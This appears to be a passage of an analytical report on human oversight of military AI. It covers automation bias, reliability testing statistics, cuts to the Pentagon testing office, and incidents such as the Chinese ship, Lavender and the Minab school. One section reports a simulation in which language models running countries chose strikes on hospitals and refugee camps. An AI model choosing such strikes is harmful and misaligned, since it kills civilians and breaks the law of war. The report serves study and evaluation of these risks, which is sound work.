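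The experiment is even weaker evidence about serving commanders under fire. A cadet answering a 12-minute survey is rested, is not under attack and cannot kill anyone by mistake. She can see the picture herself, while a commander often has only someone else's summary. The adviser in the survey was wrong about half the time and had no track record, unlike a tool that has been right for months. Participants also saw advice in nearly every round, so the survey could not measure errors of omission. The result is still encouraging, because it shows that a group of future officers could resist bad advice when they had the means to check it.

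### Trusting the machine too little

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who used a close copy of a real targeting system. They showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanations reduced this aversion and made their assessments more thoughtful. According to a reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the experiments compared AI recommendations with those of human analysts, and the preference for analysts shrank when the screen showed three pieces of source data.

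There is serious reason to doubt that operators will approve whatever the software suggests. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that people often claim, without empirical evidence, that automation bias affects targeting. The Australian Army Research Centre also observed people in realistic simulations involving lethal force, and its findings suggest that they may not always take a tool's data into account.

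Rejecting AI advice isn't always a mistake. If a strike would endanger many civilians, a careful officer should demand stronger evidence, whether a person or software recommends it. She shows algorithm aversion only if she holds software to a higher standard than an equally accurate analyst. Explanations that make her more willing to approve a strike improve her decisions only if the recommendations are usually right. Soldiers may also be more careful when they know researchers are watching than they are at the end of a long shift.

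Senior American officers say that their trust depends on how a system performs. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each rated nine imaginary uses of AI in a large war, with details that varied at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, the main changes in trust were:

| Change in the description | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
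| Highest precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a person | −0.09 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths instead of lowest | −0.31 |

These priorities are sensible, but the pilots in the engine experiment also gave sensible answers when asked. The survey also gave the officers each system's precision and the number of civilians killed. A commander using a real system has to get the precision from a tester and learns the number of deaths only afterwards, if at all. Lushenko adds that the survey did not reproduce the stress and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

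Training that only warned soldiers against trusting machines could make algorithm aversion worse. Soldiers sometimes need to learn to leave the machine alone. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. The flight computer sets the safest climb angle, and a pilot who corrects it makes a crash more likely. The manual tells pilots to stay out of the loop but watch closely.

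### Why a reliable system is harder to supervise

People pay less attention to a machine that is almost always right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. In a 2005 simulation, experienced air-traffic controllers used software that warned them of possible collisions. When the software failed near the end, far fewer of them spotted the danger than when they had worked without it.

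Suppose two analysts, Dana and Omar, each review 100 labels a day. Dana's tool gets one label in 20 wrong and Omar's gets one in 1,000 wrong. On average, Dana comes across five errors a day and soon learns what they look like, while Omar comes across one every ten working days. If a proper check takes a minute, Dana needs about 20 minutes of checking to find an error, and Omar needs nearly 17 hours. It would be natural for Omar to start skimming. The example assumes that Dana catches 80% of the errors and Omar 20%. The last column shows what happens if snow makes Omar's tool as unreliable as Dana's and he hasn't yet noticed and changed his habits.

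| Per 10,000 labels | Dana | Omar | Omar in snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by the tool | 500 | 10 | 500 |
| Errors caught | 400 | 2 | 100 |
| Errors approved | 100 | 8 | 400 |

The example shows that Pfaff, following Zerilli and colleagues, goes too far in calling failure-prone systems typically safer. In normal conditions Omar approves far fewer errors than Dana, and he still would if he caught none of his tool's errors. Dana would have to catch more than 98% of her tool's errors to match him. The better tool becomes more dangerous when conditions change and the force is relying on a reviewer who has stopped checking the output.

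Omar's commander is also unlikely to notice how weak the review has become. In 100 working days, only about ten real errors appear on Omar's screen, too few to measure how many he catches. The unit could plant wrong labels and remove them before they reached a target list. If one label in 50 were a planted error, he would meet two a day, and after a month his commander could estimate his detection rate from about 40 cases. Planted errors would also give him a reason to keep looking. But they have to resemble the tool's real mistakes, or he will only learn to spot the planted ones.

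### Losing the skill to check

People can check a machine's work only while they can still do that work themselves. Some of the clearest evidence that this skill can fade comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth that might become cancerous in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. The result is still relevant to drone video analysts, who do a similar job of searching moving images for small abnormalities.

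Newcomers who use AI may never learn the skills they need to check its work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete a task with an unfamiliar set of programming tools. Half could use an AI assistant based on a language model. On a later test without AI, the assisted developers scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, which the developers would need to do to check the assistant's work. Some of the assisted developers did well, mainly those who asked the assistant to explain things instead of handing over the whole task.

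Pfaff points out that AI adds value by relieving people of mental work, but that this also makes them less competent. Regular practice without the tool would help, but it uses some of the time the tool saves. Recruits need to start this practice early because they have no earlier skills to fall back on when the tool fails.

### What the remedies achieve

Explanations are the remedy people ask for most often when users rely on AI incorrectly, but they can make the problem worse. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model. When the model explained its answers, people relied on them more, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

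This may explain why explanations looked more useful in the Israeli experiments, if the source data on the screen gave soldiers evidence to weigh for themselves. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, similarly found that the best designs make users think critically and verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A link to the original report helps an intelligence analyst more than a polished explanation of the model's output, provided she has time to open the link.

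Telling users how confident to be in an AI system has mixed results. The label about testing nearly doubled the rate at which cadets changed their answers but had almost no effect on the matched group of civilians. A numerical score could give users more information than such a label, but only if it is calibrated.

There is better evidence for asking users for their own judgment first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it. People also liked the most effective designs least, so a force that judges software by user satisfaction might remove them. The extra step also takes time, and someone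 who has committed to an answer may stick to it even when the AI is right. The aircraft experiments can't show how large this effect is, because every participant answered before seeing any advice.

Practice on known failures comes closest to what supporters of training propose. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people manage a simulated industrial plant with the help of a diagnostic aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail, but they still didn't check everything they should have. The experiment was small, and results from aviation are mixed. Some training reduced errors of commission but not of omission, and other training reduced student pilots' errors of omission.

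Adding a second reviewer may not catch more of the software's mistakes. In experiments with flight crews, two people working together were no better than one at noticing what the automation had missed. A second analyst is more likely to help if she labels the image before seeing either the software's answer or her colleague's.

### What the training view can still claim

The evidence suggests that trained users provide some protection against bad AI advice. People differ a great deal in how well they use AI advice, and those who can do the underlying task and have practised on cases where the machine fails tend to do better. The West Point results fit this pattern, though they can't separate the effects of training from those of selection. Armed forces can also train, test and retrain their users in ways that a company selling to the public cannot.

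The case for general lessons about AI as a safeguard against misplaced reliance is much weaker. Horowitz and Kahn's participants were more suggestible when they had a little familiarity with AI, and knowing that a machine can fail does not make people check it. These findings favour courses on a particular tool, with examples of both its wrong answers and the right answers that users tend to reject. The officers Lushenko studied already value precision and human control, so another lecture on why these matter would probably achieve less than an afternoon spent finding a tool's faults.

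Trained users can't be the main safeguard against AI errors. Even on a simple task with the answer in view, cadets switched to the wrong answer in about one in 12 rounds when the AI was wrong. Real operators may have less evidence and more fatigue, and months of good results from a tool may have made them less vigilant. Their review can catch some errors, but it can't make up for a tool whose error rate nobody has measured.

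Armed forces could run an inexpensive trial to find out how much training helps. They could randomly assign half the new users of a targeting tool to practise on its known failures and give the other half the standard course. After one month and again after six, they could plant errors among the tool's labels and compare how many errors each group caught and how many correct labels it rejected.

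## Whether tests can tell a commander how reliable a system will be

If a targeting tool runs 300 times without a failure, that is evidence that it rarely fails, but not proof that it never does. A tool that fails 1% of the time would still pass all 300 trials about one time in 20, if the trials are independent. One that fails 0.5% of the time would pass them all more than one time in five.

### What a clean test supports

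If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper bound on the failure rate with 95% confidence, so 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the rate is under 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is under 0.1%.

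Each failure raises the bound, and the tester then needs more trials to support the same claim.

| Failures | Upper bound after 300 trials | Trials needed to support "under 1%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 300 |
| 1 | 1.6% | About 475 |
| 2 | 2.1% | About 630 |
| 3 | 2.6% | About 775 |

The rule also holds only if nobody has picked out the best result. Suppose 20 companies each offer a tool that fails 1% of the time, and each company runs 300 trials. There is about a 63% chance that at least one company sees no failures. A buyer would have reason to prefer that company's tool, although it is no better than the other 19.

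Even a low upper bound on the failure rate can allow many failures in a large operation. If a tool had contributed to each of the 13,000 strikes in Operation Epic Fury, a failure rate just under 0.1% would have meant about 13 failures. A commander would need about 39,000 trials without a failure to expect no more than one in an operation of that size.

### When the bound no longer applies

A failure rate estimated from tests applies only to the conditions tested. Suppose a detector fails on 0.1% of images in clear air and 10% of images with smoke. Testers who use 300 clear images have a 74% chance of seeing no failures and reporting a failure rate "under 1%". If a fifth of the images in the field contain smoke, the detector will actually fail about 2% of the time. More tests in clear air could lower the reported upper limit without changing the rate in the field.

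Adding a few smoky images doesn't solve the problem. Ten clean trials in smoke support only "under 26%" for that condition, however many clear images the testers add to the total. (The rule of three is rough for such small numbers, so this figure comes from the exact formula.)

Correlated errors also weaken a test. If the 300 images are video frames from 15 flights, frames from the same flight show much the same ground in the same light, so the detector tends to get them all right or all wrong. The test then provides little more information than 15 independent trials, which would support a claim that the error rate is under 18%. AISI had a similar problem when its cyber agents found and used things that earlier agents had left online.

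Failures in the field can also happen all at once, as with the imaginary drones that shared one fault. A tool that fails 1% of the time might work perfectly for 99 days, then get everything wrong on the hundredth, when the weather changes.

The bound also no longer holds once the maker updates the system, because a new version may be better on average but worse at something the unit depends on. Changing a language model's instructions, search tools or safeguards can have the same effect, even if the model itself is unchanged.

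Testers can quickly rerun stored images on a new version of a model to see whether it has lost an ability the old one had. This won't reveal new faults in conditions the images don't cover, and the scores mean less if the maker has trained the model on the same images. Realistic trials take much longer. The Pentagon's 30-day target for fielding new models would leave time for at most 600 trials at 20 a day. If none failed, that would be enough to support a claim that the failure rate is under 0.5%.

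### From the laboratory to the unit

Military testing in the United States usually happens in stages. The maker tests a system while building it. Government engineers then do developmental testing, which checks under controlled conditions whether the system meets its specification. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the system in realistic conditions, ideally against people playing the enemy. Some weapons and vehicles also go through live-fire tests, which measure the damage they cause or survive. After a senior official approves the system for use, tests may cover upgrades and faults that units report.

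More realistic tests usually have fewer trials. A laboratory can run a detector on 6,000 stored objects in an afternoon, while an operational test might include only a dozen flights. Twelve flights without an error support only the claim that errors will occur on under 22% of flights. The flights are mainly useful for showing whether the laboratory figures still look right when a tired operator uses the detector on a moving aircraft. If they produce far more errors than the laboratory results predict, the commander should stop relying on those results.

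Much of the detail in test results can be lost before a system reaches a unit. Suppose a detector must find 85% of vehicles. One that finds 95% by day and 60% at dusk will pass if enough of the test takes place by day. The commander may then receive a manual, a training course and confirmation that the system met the requirement, but not the dusk figure. The training of Patriot crews in 2003 did not reflect the misclassifications that tests had revealed. A system card with separate counts for each condition would preserve this detail.

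### Cuts to the operational test office

The armed services run their own tests, but an independent Pentagon office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees testing for the major programs. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader) and ended its contractor support within seven days. He said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

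GAO later audited the effects of the cut. Its figures make the cut look larger because they count all authorised civilian posts, including empty ones. The number of authorised posts fell from 126 to 30. The office was back up to 45 positions by September 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

The office oversaw 173 programs in fiscal 2025, down from 265 in fiscal 2024. The number had stayed between 237 and 266 since 2021. Some programs left the oversight list for ordinary reasons, such as finished tests or cancellation. But in February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 programs on a fast-track purchasing route, although the office had received $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of them. Staff told GAO that they each now had more programs, often outside their expertise.

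GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but it did not confirm a case of this. That absence is only slightly reassuring, because the office that would normally document shortfalls has fewer staff.

Hegseth has defended the wider policy by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He accepts that the Pentagon will make more disappointing purchases in exchange for getting useful equipment to troops sooner. The trade makes sense for faults that users notice early and can survive. But less testing makes troops more likely to face faults that appear only in combat.

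The office has also taken its annual reports off the public internet, so readers now need a Pentagon access card. An official said that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of US weaknesses from the reports. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that public reports help ensure serious faults are fixed, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). Commanders with a card can still read the reports, but the outside experts and journalists who might have pressed the maker to repair a fault before commanders got the system no longer can.

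### Models with too many uses to test

These stages suit a system that does one job and stays the same. Kane and Chaudhry argue that generative models, which do many jobs and change constantly, make the traditional approach of "test now, deploy forever" obsolete.

Suppose staff use a chatbot for 200 kinds of task. To support a claim that its error rate is under 1% on each kind, testers need at least 60,000 answers without an error. If checking an answer takes five minutes, that is 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work. In May 2026 the Pentagon increased the number of AI vendors authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Testing one model from each would take one person 20 years, and much of the work would have to be repeated for every new version.

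A random sample of real use costs less but provides little evidence about rare tasks. If 1% of prompts concern targets, a sample of 300 will contain about three such prompts. Even if the model got a third of these questions wrong, it would have about a 30% chance of answering all three correctly.

A model's reliability on one task is also a poor guide to its reliability on another. Kane and Chaudhry cite *HalluLens*, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models hallucinated on roughly 27 to 85% of short factual questions and invented answers about things that do not exist up to 94% of the time. Newer models have improved, but a single average would still hide differences this large.

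Kane and Chaudhry's main complaint is about assurance, the evidence and argument that a system is fit for a stated use. They point out that the White House memorandum NSPM-11 makes assurance one of its four pillars but doesn't name an office to do the work or direct money to it, while agencies are under pressure to field new models within a month.

Hegseth had already answered this kind of criticism for the department. In a January speech that KJZZ quotes, he called staffing and committee cycles "measured in months and years" unacceptable. He has a point, because if a test takes two years and the maker replaces the model after six months, the commander gets a precise reliability figure for a model she no longer has.

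Testing can be quick if a system is used for only a few tasks. A unit that approves a chatbot for five tasks needs to check 1,500 answers. That takes about 125 hours, so two people could finish in under two weeks. The commander would then have to stop her staff from using the chatbot for the other 195 tasks, which may be harder than running the tests.

### A test of language models in a simulated war

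Planning is especially hard to test because two competent officers may disagree about which plan is best. One solution is to count choices that are clearly wrong. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) had language models run countries in a simulated air war and counted their attacks on civilian targets. Drinkall wanted to give buyers a test to run before deployment and to give operators measures that would help them question a model's suggestions.

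In each simulation, a single model controlled six unnamed countries for 14 turns. Each country could choose up to three of 30 actions per turn, from sending messages to launching strikes. Fifteen of the 30 actions were strikes, with five each on military targets, dual-use targets such as bridges and power plants, and civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran the simulation 30 times with each of three models, dividing the runs equally among the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

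| Model | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The region made little difference to civilian strikes. Llama made significantly more civilian strikes than Gemini, while GPT-4o's average was not clearly different from either. Drinkall also estimated a death toll for each dual-use or civilian strike, based on past attacks. The average toll rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a shorter test would have made the models look safer.

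The rate of civilian strikes depends heavily on whether a trial is a single action or a whole run. Six countries choosing three actions per turn for 14 turns can make 252 choices in a run. If they used every choice, about one in 280 of Gemini's actions was a civilian strike. One run in six included at least one such strike. Actions within a run are not independent, because one country's strike can provoke another's. The rate per run is more relevant to a commander who would use a planning aid throughout a campaign.

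Choosing actions at random would have produced about 42 civilian strikes per run, so all three models mostly avoided them. But beating chance is a very low standard for obeying the law of war, and Drinkall had no human players to compare the models with. He also warns that offering so many strike options may have encouraged aggression.

Thirty runs are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Gemini attacked civilians in five of its 30 runs, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 34%. Even if a model had attacked no civilians in 30 runs, the result would have supported only the claim that its true rate was under about 10%.

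The models are also old. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 came out in 2024 and Gemini 2.5 in 2025, and Drinkall tested the ordinary commercial versions. In his tests, the models chose strikes themselves instead of recommending them to a person. Drinkall presents his results as a comparison between models, not a forecast of what they would do in a war. A commander can't treat 17% as the failure rate of her planning aid. But the fourfold gap between Llama and Gemini is a good reason to ask which model the aid uses and to have someone run a similar test on that version.

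### Ten Pentagon projects

GAO's October 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives some idea of whether project teams are ready to do this kind of work. It reports that the Pentagon had listed 378 uses of AI by February, but GAO surveyed officials about only 10 selected projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance, so the results can't be generalized to the whole department.

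KJZZ reports that six of the 10 officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. This is partly good news, because it means those teams had looked for risks. The survey result doesn't show whether the other four officials' teams had looked and found none or hadn't looked.

Testers normally check a system against its requirements. When those requirements do not align with the responsible AI tenets, as on the four officials' projects, tests can miss what the requirements leave out. For example, if no requirement mentions monitoring, a system can pass every test even though nobody has planned how to monitor it.

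Three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so their teams may not have decided yet. Monitoring is the main way to learn that a test result no longer applies. If a tool fails 1% of the time and a unit checks 20 random outputs a day, the unit will find about two failures in ten days. If an update raises the failure rate to 5%, the unit will find about ten in the same period, enough to suspend the tool and ask the maker what changed.

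The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division could help teams set up such checks, but only three of its 10 posts were filled in February. The division also leads the department's red teaming of the most advanced models, which means attacking them to find their faults, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's biography of the division's chief. By April, the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible AI plan, Military Times reports.

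The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to deal with the staffing needs and to give its responsible AI council a charter. It had done neither by 22 October, though that was only eight days after the review came out. The staffing seems likely to take longer, because officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was reorganising.

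## Whether human approval was informed in recent operations

People made the final decisions in the planned boarding of a Chinese ship in 2026, Israel's bombing of Gaza, and the US strikes on Iran. In each case, the questions are what the approver saw, what they didn't know, who did know it, and whether knowing it would have changed the decision. Most of the answers come from people who spoke to journalists anonymously, so some details are much better supported than others.

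### The Chinese ship

During the war with Iran in spring 2026, US commanders received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. A chatbot had misidentified the cargo. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials examined the report more closely and called off the operation. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. One of their four anonymous sources called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

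By the time the report reached the commanders, it no longer showed where it had come from. It began as intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it, and the chatbot drew its conclusion from a combination of public information and secret signals intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. That conclusion was harder to check than a manifest, which a colleague could have checked line by line, because a reader would first have had to work out which source supported which part of it.

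The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to treating such reports as reliable. They normally have good reason to, because a trained person has weighed the sources. This time a chatbot had done much of the weighing, but the report looked like any other, so the commanders did not know how the analyst had identified the cargo. The analyst knew, but had not noticed that the chatbot's answer was wrong.

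The missing information clearly mattered, since officials stopped the operation once they had it. If the report had mentioned that a chatbot identified the cargo, the preparations might still have gone ahead, but someone would have had a reason to check the manifest before the aircraft took off.

Officials caught the error by going back to the evidence behind the report. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes them discovering first that AI had produced the report's contents and then that the report was wrong about the cargo. It is unclear who asked for this closer look, or why. The earlier steps had not caught the error, and some probably could not have, because a pilot or the leader of a boarding team can prepare perfectly without learning what is in the hold.

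The finding also deserved extra suspicion because few cargo ships carry parts for nuclear weapons. If one in 10,000 did, and a chatbot wrongly reported such parts on one in 1,000 of the others, it would raise about ten false alarms for every real case. Earlier intelligence about this ship may have made the finding more likely to be true, but a claim this serious still needed a second source.

Several outlets call the error a hallucination, which may be right, but the chatbot could instead have drawn the wrong conclusion from a real entry. A manifest that lists vacuum pumps fits a food factory as well as a uranium enrichment plant. The chatbot could also have agreed with a suspicion that the analyst had included in the question. The cause matters for prevention because opening the source would expose an invented entry, but it might take a specialist to see that the pumps were harmless.

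The evidence for the basic sequence is moderately good, because four sources described the episode to CNN. The other outlets repeat CNN's report without independently confirming it. The evidence on the details is weak. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* notes that CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

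One successful check also doesn't show how many such errors get through. Ynet reports that, according to one source, this was not an isolated case, and that the US has no single set of rules for verifying AI-generated information before commanders use it. Preparing to board a ship at sea leaves time to reconsider, but a missile strike based on the same report might have been over before anyone looked at the manifest.

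### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel has used several AI tools to find targets in Gaza since October 2023. The Gospel searches surveillance data for buildings, equipment and people that appear to belong to the enemy, and recommends targets to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Lavender lists men whom it links to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and at one point it listed as many as 37,000.

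Most of what is publicly known about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine and Local Call, which shared the testimony with the Guardian. One officer said he would spend 20 seconds on each target and do dozens a day. He felt he had "zero added-value as a human" beyond stamping his approval. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days.

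Finding targets used to take far longer. One lecturer told the US broadcaster NPR that 20 intelligence officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, or 60 to 120 days of one officer's work per target. That isn't directly comparable with a 20-second review, because creating a target takes longer than reviewing one. But an officer with 20 seconds can't repeat any of the work that would show whether the name belongs on the list.

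The officers also said that the army approved sweeping use of Lavender after a sample of its list proved 90% accurate. This figure is the share of flags that were right, not overall accuracy. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men did not belong there. The size of the sample and the evidence the checkers used to decide whether a man was a militant are not public. If they checked 100 names, for example, the number of wrong entries on the whole list could plausibly be anywhere from about 2,000 to 6,400.

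In this case, the people who authorised the tool reportedly knew its error rate and approved it anyway. One source defended this by saying that with a junior militant "you're willing to take the margin of error". By the threshold W / (W + M), acting on a 90% chance of being right makes sense only if a wrong strike is less than nine times as bad as a missed target. That assumption is hard to defend for a junior fighter, particularly if the strike is on his home and kills his family. Even if the identification is correct, such a strike may be unlawful.

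The officer with 20 seconds had a different problem, because knowing that one name in ten is wrong doesn't show which names are wrong. Suppose a quick look catches one of the ten wrong names in every 100 and rejects none of the right ones. The officer would approve the other 99, including nine wrong ones, so about 9% of the names approved by a person would still be wrong.

Reviewers did have some other information. The Guardian reported that target researchers knew in advance how many civilians a strike on a private home was likely to kill. A senior Israeli military source said an algorithm also estimated how many civilians remained in a building and displayed the result as green, yellow or red. He called the measurement "very accurate" but offered no test results. The display is quick to read but does not show how uncertain the estimate is.

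A report on the May 2021 war by a US institute, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, found that the Gospel had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because analysts had discarded intelligence that they decided did not show a target. An analyst could not have seen this gap on the screen. Without the rejected cases, the makers could not easily train the system to recognize an innocent building, and testers could not measure how often it flagged one. The institute's vice president hoped that Israel had since fixed this. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said the system produced 100 targets a day in that war and that Israel attacked half of them. Reviewers may have rejected many of the others, or the air force may not have gotten to them.

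The army rejects much of this account. It denies using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and says Lavender is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. An army can break its own rules under pressure, so the directives don't disprove what the officers said about their own reviews. But they show that the army itself doesn't consider a name on the list sufficient grounds for an attack.

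The evidence that some reviews were extremely short is moderately good, because it includes first-hand testimony from someone who did them, but it doesn't establish that 20 seconds was the average across the army. The evidence for the 10% error rate is weaker, because nobody has published the sample behind it. The testimony reached the public through one joint investigation, so coverage in several newspapers doesn't independently confirm it.

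### The pace of the strikes on Iran

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Kane and Chaudhry put the pace at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They also cite a book on Project Maven that gives a higher rate, 5,000 targets in a day. The table divides the available time equally among the targets.

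| Pace | Time per target, one reviewer | Time per target, ten reviewers in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 strikes in 38 days | 4 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 86 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 5,000 targets in 24 hours | 17 seconds | 3 minutes |

These are not measured review times. Staff had examined many targets before the war, some of them years earlier, so review was not limited to the 24 hours in which the missiles fell. Several people also handle each target, and some targets, such as an airbase with fighters parked on the runway, need little attention on the day. But reviewers have to sleep, and they don't divide their time equally among targets. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the demand for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. Work on target lists that used to take hours took several minutes in Maven.

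To judge whether approval was informed, it is better to ask how long a useful check would take and whether the force had enough people to do it. Suppose an analyst needs 20 minutes to find out when someone last confirmed a database entry, compare it with a recent satellite image and search for the place online. Checking 1,000 targets would take about 333 hours. Ten analysts could finish in just over four eight-hour days, while one would need about 42. That is a modest amount of work for a campaign that planners can prepare in advance, if someone is assigned to do it.

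Accounts conflict on what AI contributed to the target list. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. All three accounts could describe the same process, since "generating" a target can mean anything from finding a building in an image to moving an old database entry up a list.

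### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times. Other counts are higher, including at least 175 in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The school had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A wall separating it from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Commercial satellite images from 2018 show painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The US target database still classified the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and this entry went into Maven with the other possible targets. Maven's output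 included the building among the targets recommended for the first day.

In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital tool that had no link to the main target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

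The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, roughly a year after commercial images showed the playground. Even the old image might have been enough if someone had looked at it and asked what the building was.

The information the approving commander saw on the screen is not public. Reporting suggests it was an entry for a military site, without the analyst's note. Knowing that the building was a school would almost certainly have changed the decision. The US government insists that it does not target civilians, and no account suggests that anyone ordered an attack on a building they knew to be a school.

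Some Central Command staff also misunderstood their software. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that these users relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear where they got this idea. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence that its software failed. People familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but added that users often come to understand a tool differently from how it is described in the contract.

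A commander could know how accurately Maven identifies objects and still wrongly assume that it checks whether a barracks has become a school. To avoid that mistake, she needed to know which checks the system did not perform. She could not have learned this from accuracy figures such as the Pentagon data published in 2024, which Air Force Times cites. Those data put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, and at below 30% in bad conditions. Newer versions may do better.

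Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. None of these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not required, and officials couldn't tell whether one would have raised doubts about the building. Target vetting, in which staff check the intelligence behind a target, is also optional. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether Central Command vetted this target, and that a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

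### What the inquiries have established about AI

No public evidence establishes that an AI system misidentified the school or caused the strike. The building went through Maven, but the wrong classification was years old and came from a database that people maintained. A staff working without AI could have made the same mistake using the same database.

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike, which probably resulted from a common wartime human error. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gave the same explanation. By September, the unnamed officials in the Pentagon inquiry were citing excessive reliance on AI as one cause, along with outdated intelligence, haste and staff cuts. Both accounts can be true, because software can work as designed while people wrongly rely on it to catch their mistakes.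 But the September claim still lacks official confirmation, and it concerns what some staff expected of the software, not what the software got wrong.

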